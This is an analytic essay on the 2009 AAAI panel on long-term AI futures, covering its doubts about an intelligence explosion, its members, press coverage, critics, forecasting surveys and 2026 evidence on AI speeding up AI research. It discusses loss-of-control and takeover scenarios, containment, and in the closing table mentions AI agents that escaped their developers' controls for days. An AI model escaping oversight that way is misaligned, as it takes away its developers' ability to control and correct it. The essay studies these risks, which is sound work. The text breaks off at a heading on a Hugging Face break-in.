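Intelligent machines will not be safe just because they take a long time to arrive. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, supplied the missing step in the argument. He thought the obstacles to building a reasonably intelligent system were so enormous that making it friendly would be easy by comparison. That might be true if researchers learned to control their systems in the course of making them intelligent. But they might instead learn to build capable systems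 that they do not understand. The panel's request for verification research suggests that it took this possibility seriously on a smaller scale.

At the time, the large laboratories had no serious project to build a machine that improves itself. A sceptic could have pointed this out. The interim report does not, though Horvitz's remark about the kite fits the argument. Outside those laboratories, some people were discussing or pursuing the idea. On 9 March, about two weeks after the Asilomar meeting, a small conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held an afternoon of talks that included Mark Waser's "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", according to AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule*. That October Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind the following year, spoke on machine superintelligence to about 50 people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood,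 2009) reports that his last slide set out a scenario for the early 2020s. McAllester wrote in an email that he was trying his "very hardest" to make the AI chain reaction happen.

These people were nowhere near success, so the panel could fairly discount them as an immediate danger. But firms can start projects quickly, so the absence of projects is reassuring only while it lasts. Because the panel based a long-term forecast on that absence, it should have asked somebody to keep checking for new projects. The interim report contains no such request.

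The third ground was the source of the warnings. Selman recalled that they came from outside AI and that panelists felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This deserves some weight, because people who build AI systems know how often they fail, and many of those predicting a singularity in 2009 had never built one. But their inexperience is only weak evidence that they were wrong, and people inside AI had discussed the subject too. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions of human-level AI and its consequences by Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, as well as Good. Minsky and Solomonoff were among the founders of AI, and Minsky had been president of the AAAI.

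The panel was closer to right if it meant that few insiders pressed the issue. *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, describes the concerns of Minsky and Good as occasional and philosophical, with no call to action. Good himself found it curious that so few people outside science fiction discussed whether an ultraintelligent machine would let its makers control it, and he added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The panel's terms of reference cited him, so the members had a source who was neither a futurist selling books nor a novelist.

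Together, these grounds justified not expecting a takeover soon, but they gave much weaker support to a reassuring message about the long term, which was the panel's subject. The panelists may have had better arguments in their emails and conversations at Asilomar, but the interim report would not have persuaded anyone who did not already trust them.

### Crime, privacy and machines that feign feeling

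The panel was much more concerned about nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman had asked Tambe's focus group to examine the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances. By August they were calling it the "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges", and their account of its work does not discuss timing. The name of McAllester's group also changed, from "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines" to "Pace, Concerns, Control". The interim report proposes no research guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems, though the terms of reference had raised both.

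Tambe's group gave most attention to malicious use of AI by criminals, organizations or hostile governments. Viruses and worms might learn and reason, using more and more sources of information about people. A program might study a person or an organization for a long time and then do something damaging and hard to detect. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the group thought it wise to invest in security, cryptography and ways of detecting intruders "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

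The panel was willing to act on a danger that nobody had yet observed when the danger was crime, but it treated loss of control differently, with some reason. Criminals already existed and already wrote malware, so the panel only had to imagine them with better tools. For loss of control, it would have had to imagine both a new kind of machine and a reason for the machine to resist its owners. Still, the panel could have applied the same principle to both dangers, since cheap early research into an unlikely event is worthwhile if the event would be bad enough. Its call for verification research partly did this.

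Tambe's group also hoped that AI could improve privacy by letting services adapt to their users without exposing their data. It wanted machines that could work alongside people, explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control back and forth smoothly. This practical approach to human control is relevant to the slow route to losing control, which the panel otherwise neglected. A doctor or pilot who cannot follow a machine's reasoning, or who has to take over without warning, has already lost some control of it.

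Waltz's group considered autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that make high-stakes decisions or advise people on them, such as those about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It asked whether existing law was adequate and who should be liable when such a system does something harmful that nobody foresaw. The interim report mentions weapons only in passing. Attendees were blunter with the New York Times, agreeing that robots able to kill autonomously were "either already here or will be soon".

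The group also raised, but did not answer, ethical and psychological questions about systems that show emotion they do not have, for instance by appearing to care for someone. Horvitz's sympathetic medical program had already made these questions practical. He recalled that a physician had praised the program's response to human emotion and added, "I have no time for that."

Waltz's group recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which it could have done earlier. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no member of the machine ethics community had attended the event. They had just published a book on how to build machines that act morally, so they had an interest in saying this, but they were also in a good position to know who was missing.

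### Alarm in the newspapers

The New York Times article was more alarming than the interim report. Its reporter, John Markoff, began with the self-charging robot, computer viruses that nobody could stop and drones close to killing autonomously. He then described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and wrote that they were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. A caption under the robot read, "Servant now, master later?" Readers did not learn until the fifth and sixth paragraphs that the scientists thought machines like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, were a long way off and that they generally discounted superintelligence.

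The alarm Markoff reported was real. Attendees were worried about crime, weapons and jobs, and Horvitz himself suggested that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea missing from the interim report. Markoff's main distortion was the order in which he presented the material, which would lead a hurried reader to connect the scientists' worry about criminals with the possibility of a robot becoming master.

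Markoff also reported that the scientists saw a legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and that they discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots in that context. The interim report does not mention unemployment, although the terms of reference included socioeconomic effects. This was arguably a larger omission than any about robots, because the panelists themselves thought the harm plausible.

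Tom Mitchell, a panelist from Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that he had arrived optimistic about AI and thinking that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who feared intelligent robots, were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that organizations were collecting, but it did not change his mind about superintelligence. His account fits the interim report better than Markoff's opening does.

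The coverage could not have helped the panel calm anyone. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists and considered them reasonable people, thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The blogger behind Advancing Technologies repeated the estimates of 20 and 1,000 years and said he had been reading many more like the 20-year one. He then discussed exponential progress and the possibility that machines would replace humanity.

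### Replies from Hibbard, Arel and Vinge

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written on the ethics of intelligent machines, responded to the panel in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010). He quoted the sentence about low likelihood and grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the writer Jaron Lanier. Hibbard thought that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He argued that the human mind has a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible.

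Hibbard did not dispute the panel's conclusion and conceded that people might not have to fear losing control of machines. But he argued that machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". Owners could use obedient machines to put others out of work, invade their privacy or equip a dictator with an army that would never mutiny. In the longer run, the rich could buy greater intelligence and use it to become richer, which would end social mobility and might lead to different legal rights for different levels of intelligence. He wanted regulations, treaties and support for the unemployed.

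He makes a good point that control is not enough for comfort, and it applies directly to the group's wish to share "the overall comfort of scientists". He was less fair to the panel as a whole, since Tambe's group had discussed privacy and hostile governments. His forecast also depends on a weak step, because something physically possible can still take centuries to build.

The 2012 book that reprinted the interim report included two short responses to it. Itamar Arel, who had spoken at the AGI conference in March 2009, called the report "a solid reflection" of his field's disappointment and frustration. He wrote that without a breakthrough, people inevitably think of AI as the narrow systems they already have. He expected that one might come fairly soon, probably with inspiration from neuroscience, and named deep learning as an early result.

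Arel's criticism is the strongest reply to the inference from slow progress. The panelists knew the existing systems better than almost anyone, but this knowledge would be of little use in predicting a different kind of system. He had no proof that a breakthrough was near and didn't claim any. He recommended keeping an open mind and asking in advance how long people would have before they could no longer control the machines' evolution, and how to keep the technology from adversaries. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

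Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the idea of the singularity that the panel doubted, objected less strongly than might have been expected and listed points he especially agreed with. One was that AI research is only part of a very large human undertaking, because demand for better computing and automation comes from almost every direction. Another was the value of helping people and machines work together, which he considered, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome. He thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, as they did about climate change. He expected more and more people to join in over time, mostly for happy reasons.

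Vinge's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the demand for progress comes from all sides, AI researchers cannot set the pace by themselves and their lack of alarm has little effect on the outcome. Vinge did not state this implication.

Other readers wanted to see the panel's argument. In 2010 a commenter on a web forum quoted the passage on scepticism and comfort and said they had not yet found anything the panel had published to justify it. Someone later emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the reasoning. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades.

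## How academic was the panel, and what explains its calm?

The members who supported that wording were mostly professors. Berg wanted scientists at publicly funded institutions to act before company scientists dominated their field. The 2009 panel fit that advice only in part, because its convener worked for Microsoft and two other members worked for Google. Whether the panel's calm counts as the judgement of disinterested scholars depends partly on what "academic" means.

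### Who employed the members?

The AAAI listed the 25 members by name only. IJCAI's programme for the Pasadena briefing gives employers for eight of them in July 2009, and biographies give employers for the members with company posts. For most of the others, the table gives the university where they worked for years around the time of the meeting, without evidence of their post in that month. The least certain entry is the one for Diana Spears, who taught at the University of Wyoming and later ran a small robotics company.

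| Employer in early 2009 | Members |
|---|---|
| Company | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft Research), Tom Dean (Google) |
| Company and university | Sebastian Thrun (Google and Stanford) |
| University or institute in the United States | Greg Cooper (Pittsburgh), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Oren Etzioni (Washington), Barbara Grosz (Harvard), David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon), Andrew Ng (Stanford), David Parkes (Harvard), Edwina Rissland (Massachusetts Amherst), Bart Selman (Cornell), Diana Spears (Wyoming), Peter Stone (Texas at Austin), Milind Tambe (Southern California), Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), David Waltz (Columbia), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
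| University in Canada | Craig Boutilier (Toronto), Alan Mackworth (British Columbia), Sheila McIlraith (Toronto) |
| University elsewhere | Margaret Boden (Sussex), Toru Ishida (Kyoto), Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan) |

Universities and academic institutes employed 22 of the 25 members. McAllester's institute counts as academic because it is a graduate school of computer science, although its name suggests a car maker's laboratory. All three members with company jobs appear in the AAAI's photograph of the Asilomar meeting. The six members missing from it (Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone) all came from universities.

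Dean had recently moved from academia to industry. According to his page at Brown University, he was a professor there from 1993 to 2007 and then a full-time research scientist at Google, though he kept an adjunct post at Brown, which he still considered his academic home.

Thrun held academic and industry jobs at the same time. He writes in *Sebastian Thrun*, a list of things he has built, that Google acquired his Stanford research project VuTool in 2007 and that it became Street View. When Google announced in October 2010 that it had been developing driverless cars, Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* introduced him as both a Google engineer and a Stanford professor. Business Insider's *How Google's self-driving car project rose from a crazy idea* recounts that the project had started under Thrun in 2009.

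The Asilomar attendees discussed self-driving cars as a possible threat to jobs. One of them, Thrun, was leading, or would soon lead, an unannounced project to build such cars. It is unclear whether the project had begun by that February weekend or whether his colleagues knew of it. Nobody has suggested that Thrun steered the discussion, and the chairs did raise the awkward question of who should pay when an autonomous system does harm. Still, the situation resembles the 1975 meeting, where most participants seem not to have known that two of their colleagues were inventors on a pending patent.

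Some of the professors also had business experience. Etzioni had founded several start-ups, and in 2008 Microsoft bought one of them, Farecast, which predicted airfares. Waltz had worked for a supercomputer maker and for the Japanese electronics firm NEC before he went to Columbia. Ng's best-known company jobs, at Google and Baidu, came after the panel.

### What "academic" can mean

People call a group academic when universities employ its members, a scholarly body convened it, or its members do not stand to profit from the technology they are judging. The 2009 panel was academic in all three senses, but to different degrees.

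Most of the members were university staff, with the exceptions above. The AAAI, a learned society, convened them, though the decision was largely Horvitz's. Grosz and Stone credit him with giving the panel its charge and with the intention behind it. He was both the society's president and a Microsoft employee, but there is no sign that Microsoft asked for the study or influenced it. Berg's phrase "publicly funded institutions" fits only loosely, because Harvard, Stanford, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon are private universities that depend on federal research grants.

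The panel was most clearly academic in its lack of commercial stake, if we count only stakes in general AI. No large company was yet trying to build general AI, so even Horvitz, Dean and Thrun had no stake in it. The members were independent because of when they met, not because of how Horvitz chose them. The same 25 people would have been much less independent six years later.

This sense matters most for a test of academic-first deliberation, and it makes the 2009 panel a better example than the 1975 conference, by which time a patent application had already been filed. But the independence had a drawback that Berg did not mention. People with no prospect of building something also have little reason to think hard about what would happen if they did. In early 2009 the researchers who had thought most about general AI were those trying to build it, and none of the known organizers of that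 small field was on the panel.

Even without a commercial stake, the members had interests of their own. Federal agencies, including the Pentagon's research arm DARPA, paid for much American work on AI, and DARPA had run the desert race that Thrun's car Stanley won. Researchers who depend on grants have reason to worry about public fear of their work and about rules that would slow it.

### Who was missing?

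None of the people whose warnings the panel reviewed took part. Vinge, Kurzweil and Bill Joy were not members. Neither were Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who studied risks to human survival, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing for years about how to make a self-improving machine safe. The panelists read or discussed some earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but its authors were not there to answer any mistaken objections.

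Horvitz and Selman described the group as "thoughtful computer scientists", which is nearly accurate. Boden was the main exception. According to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), her work spans AI, psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. Rissland studied how computers might reason about legal cases. The panel therefore had some contact with philosophy and law, through people who had made their careers in or close to AI, but it had no economist.

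The panel also included no members of the public, no journalists, whom the biologists had admitted in 1975, and no one who could speak for a company. Horvitz and Dean were there as researchers, and neither could commit his employer to anything. If the hope is that firms will later follow the norms that scientists set, it helps to have someone present who knows what a firm would accept. This gap is easy to overlook because advocates of early deliberation tend to regard the absence of firms as an advantage.

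The panel could have invited the critics. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before to work on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with Horvitz and Selman on its organizing committee. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman on the same stage as Bostrom, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the discussion that followed. The group photograph includes Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell and Parkes, as well as Hibbard, who had criticized the panel's reassurance, and Wallach, who had complained that nobody from machine ethics took part in 2009.

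### Was it just the evidence?

The simplest explanation for the panel's calm is that the evidence in early 2009 gave little cause for alarm. If so, we would expect researchers to have become more concerned when the machines improved, and to have cited the improvement as their reason.

The best witness is Selman, who spoke on the intelligence explosion at the San Juan meeting on 4 January 2015. In his slides, he recalled the panel's lack of urgency, then said that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers" and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally started to work.

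Selman argued that this mattered so much because once a machine could describe its own surroundings, it could use decades of older work on reasoning and planning. His example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. A robot would learn from video to recognize what people were doing, anticipate what they would do next, and use existing planning methods to put together sequences of hundreds of actions. He suspected that combining perception, learning, inference and planning in this way would be a "game changer".

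Selman also acknowledged that the field had not seen the change coming. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. In August 2015 he told Cornell's news service that face recognition was already superhuman in some ways and that Facebook could recognize faces "better than any of us" (Ju, 2015, *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*).

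All this fits the evidence explanation well. Selman tied the change of mood to a technical event that can be dated, since the neural network from Toronto won its image-recognition contest in 2012. His testimony is limited, though, because he was one man remembering a group, his audience had gathered partly out of concern, and "a good fraction" could mean a fifth or a half.

Another difficulty is that if the evidence alone had produced the calm, other informed people looking at the same evidence in the same weeks should have been calm too.

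### What the AGI researchers thought in March 2009

About two weeks after the Asilomar meeting, people working on general AI met at the AGI-09 conference. Three researchers asked some of them when they expected general AI to arrive. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarized the results for a popular audience, and *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported them in full.

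The sample had only 21 people. Eleven were in academia, including six doctoral students and four faculty members. Three led research at independent AI organizations and three at information technology organizations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit organization and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. By employer, this group was much less academic than the panel.

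The survey covered several milestones, including doing Nobel-quality science and passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first, and agreed only that superhuman intelligence would not precede the others. They thought an extra $100 billion a year would speed up progress by only a few years, although some answered about $1 billion instead because of a typo. Several feared that so much money would distract scholars or entrench one approach, and one said that AGI needed theory more than investment.

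They disagreed more about danger. In the survey, they estimated how likely the first machine to pass the test was to turn out badly for humanity if an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company built it. Four of the 21 put the probability above 60 per cent in all three cases. Some worried about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it.

The two groups were answering different questions, so their views conflict less than they first appear to. The survey asked how bad things would be if a certain machine existed, while the panel judged how likely radical outcomes were at all. Someone who saw a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI in their lifetime, and a 60 per cent chance that it would go badly if it arrived, would put the overall risk at 6 per cent, which they might well call low. The larger disagreement was probably over timing, and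 even there the groups overlapped, since some panelists thought human-level AI could be 20 years off.

The survey was biased in the opposite direction from the panel. People who think general AI is centuries away seldom travel to a conference on it, and AI Impacts notes that attendees were probably highly selected for optimism about timing. Ben Goertzel, one of the three people who ran the survey, was trying to build general AI and had helped found the conference series. The respondents also interpreted the Turing test differently, some apparently thinking of a five-minute chat and others of an hour-long conversation.

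### Did Horvitz pick a calm panel?

If selection explains the calm, researchers chosen in another way should have given different answers, and the AGI-09 survey suggests that they did. An earlier poll also supports this explanation. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, organizers asked a handpicked group of academic AI researchers when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues report that 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never". These researchers were probably closer in outlook to the panelists than the people at AGI-09 were.

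Horvitz chose panel members for their standing in the field, which tends to favour people whose views the field already shares. Grosz, Waltz, Mitchell and Mackworth had all been AAAI president before him. Harvard, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Toronto supplied two members each, and Dean and Wellman had written a textbook on planning together. These were ordinary choices, since a president who wants a respected report asks respected colleagues, whom he is likely to know already.

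But Horvitz did not choose panelists for agreement, since he gave the focus group on control to McAllester, who expected machines to improve themselves eventually and thought it dangerous. A later poll also suggests that the two communities were closer than they appear in the surveys of 2006 and 2009. PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, published the results, which came from 170 responses collected a few years after the panel. The median respondent from the AGI conferences gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040, and the median in a sample of the hundred leading AI researchers was 2050. That ten-year difference is small beside the panel's own range of 20 to 1,000 years.

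This comparison has weaknesses too. Fewer than a third of the leading researchers answered, and those who found the subject silly may have ignored the questionnaire. The poll also came after neural networks had begun to succeed, so it may reflect the change of mood that Selman described. Its definition of human-level AI was easier to meet than simulating every aspect of intelligence, which might explain why only 4 per cent chose "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of existing.

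Even perfect selection would not have produced reliable forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, could not distinguish experts' predictions about AI from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. The panel's 20-year estimate was the conventional one, and the members who thought it might take 1,000 years were the outliers. Selection explains part of the calm, in particular why nobody on the panel was likely to press the outsiders' case, but a differently chosen panel would not obviously have made better forecasts.

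### Old promises

AI researchers had a professional reason to distrust bold predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments that had funded such hopes lost patience in the 1970s. A hostile 1973 review by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts in Britain, and American agencies became more demanding. A second boom, in programs that imitated specialists' reasoning, collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers call these downturns "AI winters", and the older panel members had worked through at least one.

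We would expect people with this history to doubt bold claims, both hopeful and frightening, and the panel did call both utopia and catastrophe unlikely. When Horvitz and Selman measured the field's progress against past "hopes and expectations", they came close to admitting that earlier promises still coloured its judgement. Arel also began his comment on the interim report with the "great naiveness" of the early decades. Outside the mainstream, several AGI-09 respondents also cited Japan's failed Fifth Generation project as a reason not to expect much from a crash programme.

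It is still hard to say how much this memory influenced the panel. No member is on record as citing the funding collapses as a reason to discount loss of control. Many AI specialists and their audiences were also cautious before the first winter. When Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London in 1972, most thought that something like human-level intelligence would take 50 years or more. And if the memory had strongly influenced researchers, a few years of success with images and speech should not have weakened its influence as fast as Selman says they did. The memory probably made the panelists slower to take predictions seriously without determining their conclusions.

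### Answering the "technorati"

Horvitz felt he had to answer alarmed people, including what he called "the rising voice of the technorati". If a wish to answer them shaped the outcome, the panel's public statements should sound calmer and more united than its members were.

Good support for this comes from the chairs' silence about McAllester's unease and from a talk Horvitz gave in December 2016. When he summarized the findings there, he did not repeat the phrase about overall scepticism. His slide on the longer term has "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence". Under the shorter term he listed the chance of surprises and the advice to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning, which does not appear in the interim report.

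Hindsight may have helped him remember that advice, because the jump had happened by 2016. But McAllester's remarks from 2009 show that members already disagreed about superintelligence, so some of the calm probably came from the chairs averaging the members' opinions for an anxious readership.

The wish to respond to the technorati, however, explains the tone of the interim report better than it explains the opinions behind it. Horvitz and Selman could have replied that their colleagues disagreed and that nobody knew how likely an intelligence explosion was. That would have been a good answer, though a less reassuring one. They instead described an explosion as unlikely, which suggests that they, or at least most members of the panel, believed it was.

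### Did money keep the panel calm?

If commercial interest made the panel complacent, the members with company jobs should have been calmer than the professors, and researchers should have become calmer as more money came into the field.

The first is hard to check because Dean and Thrun left no public remarks on superintelligence from those months. Horvitz had mixed feelings, which put him nearer the middle of the panel than the calm end. McAllester, the most worried member, was an academic, but he can't represent the other 21.

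The second can be checked, and the opposite happened. Between 2012 and 2014 companies began to spend more on AI than ever before. *AI, Robotics, and Smart Contracts* (Omohundro, 2015) lists Amazon's purchase of the warehouse-robot maker Kiva for $775 million, new AI laboratories at Facebook and eBay, eight acquisitions by Google in 2013, and IBM's commitment of $1 billion to its Watson system. At the San Juan meeting, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained what was driving the companies. Once a technology such as speech recognition works well enough for people to use, he said, small improvements are worth billions, and he called the result an industry arms race. Selman saw his colleagues become more concerned during these same years.

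Some of the concern came from inside the companies. DeepMind's three founders were on the committee that organized the San Juan conference, a year after Google bought their firm. One of them, Shane Legg, had been presenting his scenario for the 2020s in London while the academic panel was reassuring the public. If independence from commerce let people see danger, one would expect the panel to have been more worried than the founders.

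Commercial interest may still have reduced researchers' concern. Better machine perception probably caused both the investment and the worry, and researchers might have worried even more if companies had not been hiring them. Money could also increase concern. In 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Ju reports that part of it paid for a project by Selman and his colleague Carla Gomes on whether superintelligence is possible and when it might arrive. Selman had described his change of view before he had the grant, so the grant can't have caused it, though such grants may have made others readier to share his view.

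A professional interest fits the 2009 panel better than a commercial one. The interim report proposes only more research, vigilance, explanation to outsiders and contact with scholars in other fields, none of which would have required a panelist to stop doing anything. Yet the members had apparently talked about restraint. Horvitz's 2016 slide lists "Research guidelines, relevance of containment" among the longer-term findings, which matches his remark to the New York Times about a high-security laboratory. The chairs may have left restraint out in 2009 because the members could not agree on it, or to save it for the final report.

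## How have the panel's judgements held up?

Events have overtaken some of the panel's judgements, but few were precise enough to prove wrong. The table grades the main ones. Its last column is separate because a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong, as when someone says a die will probably not land on six and it does.

| Judgement in 2009 | What has happened since | Specific enough to be wrong? | Reasonable in 2009? |
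|---|---|---|---|
| AI's progress was steady and somewhat disappointing | Neural networks sped it up within about three years | Yes, as a description, and it was true; the panel never said how long it would last | Yes for the next few years, weakly for the long term |
| An intelligence explosion was unlikely | None has occurred, but AI now speeds up AI research | No: the panel gave no date, probability or definition | Yes as a doubt, less so as a reason for comfort |
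| Large-scale loss of control was unlikely | AI agents have escaped their developers' controls for days, and people have then stopped them | Partly: the panel did not define "large-scale" | Yes as a doubt, less so as a reason for comfort |
| Human-level AI would take 20 years (some members) or 1,000 (others) | Experts still disagree about the date and about what would count | Only at the short end, which falls in 2029 | Yes |
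| Criminals and hostile governments might exploit AI | They have | Yes about the kind of harm, no about the date | Yes |
| Machines that feign feeling would raise ethical problems | They have, and the disputes have reached the courts | Yes about the kind of harm, no about the date | Yes |
| Researchers should find better ways to verify complex systems | Developers' own systems keep surprising them | It was advice, so it could be bad but not false | Yes |

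### The end of slow progress

The panel's description of AI progress as slow was fair in February 2009 and out of date by about 2012. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, that length grew about threefold a year before 2024, which was already fast, and has since grown about tenfold a year. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks had become too short to measure the strongest models reliably.

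One cause of the change was already under way in a panelist's laboratory. In June 2009, four months after the Asilomar meeting, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) showed how to train neural networks much faster on the chips that draw the images in video games. Its third author, Andrew Ng of Stanford, sat on the panel.

A neural network contains many numbers, called parameters, and training gradually adjusts them until the network handles its examples well. Larger networks can capture more complicated patterns but take longer to train. The networks in the paper learned from unlabelled data, such as unsorted photographs, and a large one could take weeks to train on an ordinary processor. Training mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which a graphics processor can split among hundreds of small cores running at once.

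The main difficulty was moving the data. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, the calculation took 0.5 per cent of the time, and moving numbers to and from the chip took the rest. So they kept all the parameters in the graphics card's own memory and sent over the training examples in large batches. A network of 45 million parameters could then process a million examples in about 29 minutes instead of more than a day. At best, their method was about 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. They could train a network of 100 million parameters in about a day. The four earlier networks they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

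Raina and colleagues also gave a reason to want such large networks. In spelling correction and language modelling, simple programs had beaten more sophisticated ones because people could train them on far more data. The Stanford group suspected that neural networks, too, might improve greatly with size. Ng pursued the idea at Google, where in 2012 he co-authored work that used 16,000 processor cores. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes it as improving greatly on earlier results just by using more computation. Leading AI companies have since spent enormous sums on the same bet.

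The paper would not have been an obvious signal to the panel. It presented a faster way to train one family of models, a common kind of claim at a machine-learning conference, and did not mention general AI. It was also only partly right about what would succeed. The Toronto network that transformed image recognition in 2012 did run on graphics processors, but it learned from labelled pictures. When Selman later said that the field had not predicted deep learning's success, he was describing the experts' view accurately.

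Still, neural networks had lacked computing power, and Ng's group had just found that a desktop graphics card could supply nearly 100 times as much. The panel could have learned this by asking each member what was holding the field back and what would happen if that obstacle went away. The question was within the remit of Tambe's focus group, whose original title included the timing of disruptive advances. Nobody has said whether Ng raised the subject at Asilomar, and the interim report doesn't mention it.

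### AI that does AI research

Good's intelligence explosion would need what AI companies now call *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. No company claims to have reached it, but several publish figures on how much of their research is already done by AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It also said that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

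The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are more relevant, though the company produced them itself. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents could complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

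The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside organisation, which on 5 November published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic that drew on interviews, confidential research and unreleased models. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR cautioned that this figure was uncertain. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have been progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

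Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic's progress has sped up by far less than that, so either people overrate the help they get, or much of the work of improving a model, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, does not speed up when employees work faster.

Other findings give reason for caution. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its latest public model, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues judged in a paper that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to make progress self-sustaining. METR's estimate rests partly on models that the public cannot use, so it may not conflict with the system card. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant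 contributions to the most important stages of training.

Improving AI may become difficult enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, but that does not seem to have happened yet, since METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that researchers may hit an obstacle. Both views rest on only one year of data from one company, which is thin evidence.

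The panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion has therefore not been refuted, partly because it was too vague. But two likely reasons for it no longer hold, since progress is no longer slow and large companies are now working on machines that do AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it has said that people should not read its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

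McAllester came closer to the actual course of events. He predicted two milestones, easy conversation with computers and then a chain reaction of self-improvement, and he had the order right, though his timing of "the next couple of decades" was loose. Computational Complexity records that he also thought computers would eventually be fun to talk to. Chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people have met the first milestone by any ordinary reading, and the 2026 figures are the first measurements that bear directly on the second.

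Outsiders can also check reassurances about AI risk better now than they could in 2009. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that it did not adequately support the claim. The claim may still have been true. Unlike the 2009 panel, though, Anthropic had written down its reasons and shown them to a critic.

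### The Hugging Face break-in

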